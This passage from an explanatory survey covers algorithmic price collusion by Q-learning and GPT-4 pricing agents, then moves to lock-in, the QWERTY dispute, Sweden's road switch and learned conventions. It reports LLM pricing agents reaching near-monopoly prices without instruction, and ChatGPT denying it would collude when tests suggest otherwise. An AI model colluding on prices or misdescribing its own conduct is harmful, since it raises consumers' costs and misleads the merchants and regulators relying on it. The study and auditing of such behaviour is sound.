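Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, make the general case for failed learning. In their simulations of battery operators, programs quickly reached decisions that looked collusive, and they argue that the cause could be imperfect exploration and not sophisticated strategy. This matters for how long high prices last. If firms charge them only because they have never found out that undercutting pays, one firm that searches more thoroughly could end them. If the prices are an equilibrium, better search finds nothing to exploit. (More exploration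 isn't a remedy in every design, since Wang and Wu showed that exploration that fades as profits rise can itself select collusion.)

In their reply, *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) accept that programs sometimes reach high prices in markets where collusion is impossible, and call this spurious collusion. They still class their own 2020 results as genuine collusion, because prices responded to forced cuts and profits depended on the weight given to the future. They consider high prices spurious when they come from very high starting estimates, like those in the programs of Asker and colleagues.

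The most thorough test so far, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), goes against them. The researchers trained 1,024 pairs in the 2020 market and then froze their policies. After a forced price cut, 98% of pairs returned to their previous pattern, as in the original study. But when the researchers forced one firm to *raise* its price to the monopoly level, the other still cut its own in 94% of pairs, to about 1.51 on average. Epivent and Lambin, who had found the same response earlier, noted that an equilibrium strategy could punish any departure from the usual price, even an increase, although no documented human cartel behaves that way.

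The return to high prices is weak evidence of punishment. With frozen policies, each of the 225 possible pairs of prices leads to exactly one next pair, so prices must eventually settle into a repeating cycle. In 89% of the trained pairs of firms, there was only one such cycle, so prices returned to it after any disturbance. Even firms with random numbers in place of learned estimates returned to their old prices in 70% of trials, though they took nearly three times as long.

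Calvano and colleagues pointed out that after a small forced price cut, both firms cut further. This is evidence against the simplest mechanical account, in which prices just settle back to their earlier level. But a table of learned responses need not bring prices back directly, so the further cuts don't establish that the firms have learned to punish.

A better test is how much a firm could gain by deviating, and the results conflict. A single-round price cut was unprofitable in 92% of the frozen pairs. But when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible plan against each partner's frozen policy, it earned an average of 17.5% more than the learned policy, and in all but one pair, at least one firm could improve. Calvano and colleagues had reported that about half of their sessions ended in a Nash equilibrium. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier check covered only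 one-step changes. They also trained their pairs differently, for a fixed two million rounds, but firms in five pairs trained to the 2020 stopping rule could still gain an average of 10.4%. Five pairs is a small sample, so a larger run under the original conditions would be useful.

On present evidence, the high prices these simple programs reach are robust but mostly aren't equilibria. However, *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) describes a more advanced class of algorithms that, in some runs in the same market, learned genuine collusion, with strategies that were best replies to each other. These algorithms also learned to collude much faster than Q-learning.

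The dispute also involves another routine setting, the number of prices a program can choose from. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that, with the same amount of training, increasing the number of allowed prices from 15 to 200 lowered average prices from 64% to 23% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels. Calvano and colleagues, who trained until behaviour was stable, still found a profit gain of 70% with 100 prices. A finer price list may therefore mostly delay high prices.

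### Two endings for one prompt

Pricing programs built on language models skip the long training, and their designers steer them with text. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the same market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 past rounds, and it could leave notes for its next turn. The models' weights never changed, as with the language models that form naming conventions.

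All agents had instructions to make long-run profit their top priority and to explore different strategies. One version of the prompt repeated the profit goal and added that the agent should avoid anything that would "undermine profitability". The other encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither version mentioned collusion or retaliation.

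In 21 runs with each version of the prompt, both led to prices above the competitive level. The version that mentioned undercutting led to an average price of 1.69 and a profit gain of about 55%. The other led to substantially higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and to profits close to the monopoly maximum. When Fish and colleagues asked agents with either version whether undercutting usually sells more, all of them answered yes, so the hint about sales didn't give them new information. The two versions differ in several phrases, so the experiment doesn't show which words made the difference.

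The agents' notes give some idea of how the wording worked, since agents given the wording that led to higher prices wrote more about avoiding price wars. To test whether such notes affect prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs to an early round, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and erased its other notes. The agent's price rose by 0.039 on average, about 5% of a monopolist's markup over cost, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Erasing the notes may also have affected prices, but that can't explain why they moved in opposite directions.

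More careful wording may well not fix the problem. Fish and colleagues changed the undercutting version to say that earlier profit is always better than later profit, which should make future punishment matter less. The average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars. Mentioning the future at all may have drawn the agents' attention to it.

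Prompt wording also affected profits in auctions where two agents bid for an item they valued equally. Agents told that lower bids mean lower payments each made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, compared with 0.6% for agents told that higher bids win more often.

In February 2026 the researchers repeated the pricing experiment with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79 and the profit gain about 43%, so the tendency was weaker but still present after two years of model development. They reran only the higher-priced version, so it's unclear how much the wording still matters. They also didn't calculate whether either agent could have gained by deviating. The agents tended to follow each other's price changes, more strongly with the higher-priced version, but the Q-learning dispute shows that such a pattern is weak evidence of punishment.

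### Petrol stations and other real markets

In the best-known field study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu examined German petrol stations. Profit margins rose after stations adopted pricing software, but only at stations with local competitors. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, because better demand forecasts should also have helped stations with no competitors.

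The German study can't show how the software weakened competition, because the researchers couldn't see the programs and had to infer which stations had adopted them from abrupt changes in pricing. Learned punishment, failed learning and a hand-written rule to match a nearby station could all produce similar margins. Slow trial and error at the stations themselves is an unlikely explanation. According to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, prices in the German data changed about once an hour, and at that rate a million rounds of Q-learning would take 114 years.

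Evidence from other markets is mixed. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams and others in which markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, though firms with growing markups may also be more likely to buy such software. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, notes evidence that landlords' algorithms make rents more responsive to market conditions, which can lower rents in a downturn. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a research review, describes the size of the threat from self-learning programs as still in dispute.

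### Rules for algorithm design

Competition law mostly targets agreements, and none of these programs made one. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (2024) summarises a US Senate bill, introduced in January 2024, that would ban pricing algorithms that facilitate collusion by using competitors' non-public data. The ban wouldn't cover the simulated firms, which used only each other's public prices and their own results. The bill would also create a tool for auditing algorithms, which could be more relevant. In 2026 Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department said that a company can't claim a serious compliance programme if nobody understands how its pricing technology works.

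Asking a pricing program whether it will collude is no substitute for testing it. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, its answer was no, and a merchant could reasonably have believed that.

Abada and Lambin found that a regulator could bring their simulated market closer to the socially desirable outcome by intervening while the pricing programs were learning. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* suggests adding a penalty to the Q-learning update, but the right size depends on the market, so a regulator would need to know much about demand. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could obtain suspect programs and test them in a simulated copy of the industry. The test would have to include the other firms' programs, because a program that keeps prices high in its own market could look competitive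 against unfamiliar rivals. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired frozen programs from separate training runs, prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

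## How firmly a convention locks in, and what it takes to leave it

The simulated pricing programs returned to high prices after a forced price cut, but their profits fell immediately when their partners changed. A convention can survive one kind of disturbance but not another, so how long it lasts depends on which disturbances occur after the influence that selected it ends.

A convention's most basic protection is that no player gains by abandoning it while the others follow it. This protects it when one player changes, but not when several change together, which exploration that never fades will eventually cause.

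Exploration does fade in most training runs. In the population of 20 stag hunters, it takes eight simultaneous mistakes to start a move to hare. Suppose each hunter's chance of a mistake in round t is 1/t, and hunters correct their mistakes in the next round. The chance of eight mistakes in round t is then at most 125,970/t⁸. Over all rounds after the hundredth, these chances add up to less than one in five billion. A group still hunting stag at round 100 will almost certainly hunt stag forever, although its members never completely stop exploring.

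People also invest in a convention as they use it, which makes it harder to leave over time. A typist practises a keyboard layout, for example, and a company builds equipment around a standard.

### Early adopters and late subsidies

The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled conventions that gain value with use in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and then in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). People arrive one at a time, in random order, and each makes a permanent choice between technologies A and B. Half of them, type R, naturally prefer A, and the other half, type S, prefer B. Both technologies improve with use, so payoffs also depend on how many people have already chosen each one, n_A and n_B. With made-up numbers, the payoffs might be:

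| | Choose A | Choose B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 10 + n_A | 7.5 + n_B |
| Type S | 7.5 + n_A | 10 + n_B |

At first everyone follows their own taste. Once A is three ahead, even S types choose it, because the lead is worth more than the 2.5 they give up. From then on everyone chooses A and its lead keeps growing. B wins in the same way if it gets three ahead.

Suppose ten people arrive in the order R, S, R, R, R, S, S, S, S, R. The first five choose A, B, A, A, A, which puts A three ahead. The sixth, an S, would get 11 from B and 11.5 from A, so chooses A. The remaining four do too, and A wins nine to one. If the same ten people arrive in the order S, R, S, S, S, R, R, R, R, S, B wins nine to one.

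Until lock-in, each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one, and it takes nine arrivals on average for either A or B to get three ahead. When A's lead is d, its chance of winning is (d + 3)/6. If the first arrival is an S who chooses B, A's chance is 1/3. Paying that person slightly more than 2.5 to choose A instead would raise A's chance to 2/3.

A late payment achieves much less. After the ten arrivals that favoured A, the next S would need more than 5.5 to choose B, and the required payment rises by 1 with every further adopter of A. Paying one person to choose B also wouldn't change the next person's choice. This is why Arthur concludes that ordinary taxes and subsidies can't easily undo lock-in.

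The winner may also be the worse technology. Suppose everyone has the same tastes, and A is worth 10 plus 1 for each earlier adopter of A, while B is worth 8 plus 2 for each earlier adopter of B. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone after that. The eleventh person gets 20, but would have got 28 if the first ten had all chosen B.

These results depend on returns that keep growing. Arthur notes that if improvements level off, both technologies can survive. His adopters also never reconsider their choice. Players in a repeated game can, so we need to ask how long they will stay with a convention.

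### Waiting for enough mistakes

If leaving a convention takes m simultaneous mistakes, and each player makes one with probability ε, the expected wait grows roughly as 1/εᵐ. The number of mistakes needed therefore determines how long an equilibrium lasts, as well as whether it is stochastically stable. Halving ε makes the wait about 256 times as long for 20 stag hunters, where m is 8, and about 4,096 times as long for 20 hare hunters, where m is 12.

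Larger populations need more simultaneous mistakes to leave a convention. If 100 stag hunters meet at random, 40 of them must hunt hare by mistake in the same round. With ε at 0.01, that happens about once in 10⁵² rounds.

The economist Glenn Ellison showed in 1993 that the wait can be far shorter when players meet only their neighbours. Suppose the 100 hunters stand in a ring, and each plays only with the hunters on either side. A stag hunter with one hare-hunting neighbour faces stag half the time, which is below the threshold of 0.6, and so switches to hare. If two adjacent hunters slip together, each gives the other a reason to keep hunting hare, and the hunters on either side of them switch too. Hare then spreads around the whole ring. With 100 adjacent pairs and ε at 0.01, two adjacent hunters slip together about once in 100 rounds, and more often in a larger ring.

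This shortcut leads only to the risk-dominant equilibrium. A hare hunter in the ring switches to stag only if both neighbours hunt stag, so two adjacent hare hunters never switch. Moving the whole ring to stag would take at least 50 simultaneous mistakes, compared with 60 when everyone meets at random. The shortcut also doesn't exist when two conventions are equally good, because a player whose neighbours follow different conventions is then indifferent between them.

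### The keyboard dispute

Economists have long argued over whether real markets get stuck with inferior conventions, and their usual example is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to a typewriter of the 1870s whose metal typebars tended to jam. The industry made the layout standard in the 1890s, after better machines had largely removed the original reason for it.

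David attributes this to touch typing, which typists first learned on QWERTY machines. Employers wanted keyboards that typists already knew, and typists wanted to learn the layout they were most likely to meet, so each new user made QWERTY more attractive to others. Changing keyboards also cost much less than retraining typists, so makers of rival machines adopted QWERTY.

David considers QWERTY "the wrong system" because of a rival layout that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. US Navy experiments in the 1940s reportedly showed that retraining typists on Dvorak's layout would pay for itself within ten days.

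Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior. Their summary in Reason, *Typing Errors* (1996), describes a Navy study in which 14 typists retrained on Dvorak's layout improved by 75%, while 18 given more QWERTY training improved by 28%. But the study measured the Dvorak group's starting and final speeds with single tests, and the QWERTY group's with averages of four tests. Averaging the early tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured improvement by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent, appears to have run the study himself.

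Liebowitz and Margolis put more weight on a 1956 US government test led by Earle Strong. Ten typists trained on the Dvorak layout for four hours a day and needed well over 25 days to regain their old QWERTY speed. They then improved more slowly than ten matched typists who received further QWERTY training. But the groups were small, and Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout* reports that Dvorak's supporters accuse Liebowitz and Margolis of leaving out relevant facts about Strong.

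A smaller study from 1973 shows why an experienced typist might reasonably stay with QWERTY even if Dvorak's layout is slightly better. After 104 hours of training on Dvorak, six typists were 2.6% faster than they had been on QWERTY. Someone who types four hours a day would save about six minutes daily, so it would take roughly four years to save as much time as the training took. Some of the gain may also have come from the extra practice. A beginner has no old skill to lose, but will still come across QWERTY keyboards almost everywhere.

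Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, argue that QWERTY suited its first machine very well because it rarely put letters that often occur together on adjacent typebars. In a 145,000-word book by Mark Twain, consecutive letters are on adjacent typebars 146 times with QWERTY, but would be 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout on the same machine. They also think that alternatives offer little improvement today. Their comparison counts only ten common letter pairs and five common triples, which is too few to establish this, but the ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite also find differences of only a few percent.

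The evidence for lock-in is much better than the evidence that it has left people worse off. QWERTY outlived the machine it was designed for, and few people have switched, although changing layouts on a computer is free. Liebowitz and Margolis take this as a sign that Dvorak's layout has no real advantage. But David's account predicts the same behaviour, because people would still have to retrain. Arthur's model shows that a market can lock in a much worse technology, but the keyboard is a poor example of this.

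### Sweden changes sides

Some conventions are too dangerous to leave gradually. Swedes drove on the left until 1967, although people in neighbouring countries drove on the right and most Swedish cars were suited to that, with the steering wheel on the left. In a 1955 referendum, about 83% of voters opposed switching. Parliament approved the switch anyway in 1963, and the authorities spent the next few years preparing roads, signs and a large publicity campaign.

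Sweden banned most traffic on the night it switched to driving on the right, 3 September 1967. At 4:50 in the morning, the drivers still on the road stopped and moved to the right-hand side, and at 5:00 they drove on.

A driver who switched a day early or a day late would have risked a crash. The announcement gave all drivers a reason to expect the others to switch at the same moment, so the country avoided a period when people drove on both sides. Arthur uses the side of the road as an example of a convention that small inducements to individual drivers probably couldn't change.

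Independent learners can't act on an announcement, so someone has to change what they experience instead.

### Committed agents that leave

In the experiments on committed minorities among people and language models, the minority stayed until the end. Marchant (2017) tested what happens when the minority leaves. His thesis, *Convention Emergence and Destabilisation in Multi-Agent Systems*, builds on his work with Nathan Griffiths. In one set of simulations, 5,000 Q-learners played with their neighbours in a network with a few highly connected hubs. They chose among ten actions, gaining 4 if they matched and losing 1 if they didn't.

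After 1,500 steps, when the learners had an established convention, Marchant made some of the best-connected agents always play a different action. He later let them learn again:

| Committed agents | Steps committed | Result after they stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (4%) | 500 | The old convention recovered, on average |
| 200 (4%) | 1,000 | The new convention replaced it |
| 400 (8%) | 500 | The new convention replaced it |

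In the first case, the intervention ended when the new convention had nearly as many followers as the old one. It failed for the same reason that a bonus fails when it ends just before the tipping point.

Overturning a convention took far more effort than choosing one at the start. When Marchant introduced committed agents in the first step, five agents committed for about 60 steps were as effective as five committed permanently. That is 300 agent-steps, the number of agents multiplied by the time they stay committed. With 200 agents, 100,000 agent-steps weren't enough to overturn the established convention reliably. Starting the early intervention 100 steps late cut its success by more than half, and starting it at step 300 worked no better than chance.

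Displacing an established convention takes fewer resources with many committed agents for a short time than with a few for a long time. Marchant found that as the number of agents rose, the time they needed fell more than proportionally, so total resource use fell, though with diminishing returns. This held even when better-connected agents required more resources.

In a real population, an operator can't keep repeating the intervention to find the shortest one that works. Marchant suggests ending it once the new convention has 1.5 times as many followers as the old one. In simulations, this rule led to almost the same costs as finding the minimum by trial and error. But he stopped those runs as soon as they reached that ratio, so they don't directly test whether the new convention lasted.

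Conventions were harder to overturn in clustered networks, where an agent's neighbours are often neighbours of one another. In networks of 20,000 agents, even when the agents pushing for change stayed committed, guaranteeing it took about 6% of the agents in a network with hubs and 14.5% in a clustered one. This is compatible with Ellison's result because Marchant's ten actions all have the same payoff, so none has the advantage that lets hare spread around the ring.

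In the clustered network, committed agents also worked better when they were close together than when Marchant spread them across the best-connected positions. He thinks a compact group can influence the agents around it with less risk that those it converts will return to the old convention.

### Training on other games

Marchant's learners kept playing the same game after the intervention. Neural networks often go on to train on other tasks, and that training may undo a convention that would last indefinitely in an unchanged game.

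In *Learning Correlated Equilibrium Via Neural Network Regret Minimisation*, a student dissertation published by the University of Warwick, Sampat (2026) trained two networks that take the payoffs of a two-player game as input and choose between two actions. Training reduced each network's regret, measured here as how much it could have gained by choosing differently. Pre-training used about 2 million stag hunts, starting with easy ones in which hunting stag together had a far higher payoff than hunting hare. By the end of this stage, the networks reached the payoff-dominant equilibrium in 99.5% of test games where it differed from the risk-dominant one.

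Sampat then trained the networks on about 3 million random games. The payoff-dominant share fell to zero early in this second stage and stayed negligible. The networks switched to the risk-dominant equilibrium in some stag hunts and mixed the two actions in others.

The likely reason is that a network uses the same weights for every game, so an update that improves its play in one game can also change its play in another. When both networks hunt stag, they are at a Nash equilibrium and neither has any regret, so the stag hunt itself gives them no incentive to change. But training on other games can change both networks at once, and the equilibrium doesn't protect the convention against that. In the running example, if both networks' probability of hunting stag drifts from 0.99 to 0.55, it falls below the tipping point of 0.6, and more practice on the stag hunt will then move them toward hare.

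Sampat reports only one run, and the networks were still far from equilibrium in many games. In random games, the larger of the two players' regrets averaged 14% of the payoff range, and Sampat counts play as an equilibrium only when that regret is below 1%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that later training can erase a convention, but weak evidence about what replaces it.

Sampat also sees traces of the pre-training in a set of 16 standard games. In three of them, the networks still chose the payoff-dominant equilibrium even though a different one was risk-dominant. But they might have done so without any pre-training. Condorelli and Furlan (2025), whose method Sampat adapted, found that networks trained solely on random games chose the risk-dominant equilibrium in only about 80% of coordination games.

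A convention may last longer if later training continues to support it. Lowe and colleagues' agents kept their English better when self-play alternated with human examples. In another of Sampat's experiments, networks learned to follow a mediator's recommendations in games where doing so gave both players a higher payoff than any Nash equilibrium. After training moved on to a wider range of games, the success rate was only 43%. Sampat then changed the objective, penalising networks throughout training whenever they could gain by departing from a recommendation. These networks learned to follow recommendations even in coordination games they hadn't seen before.
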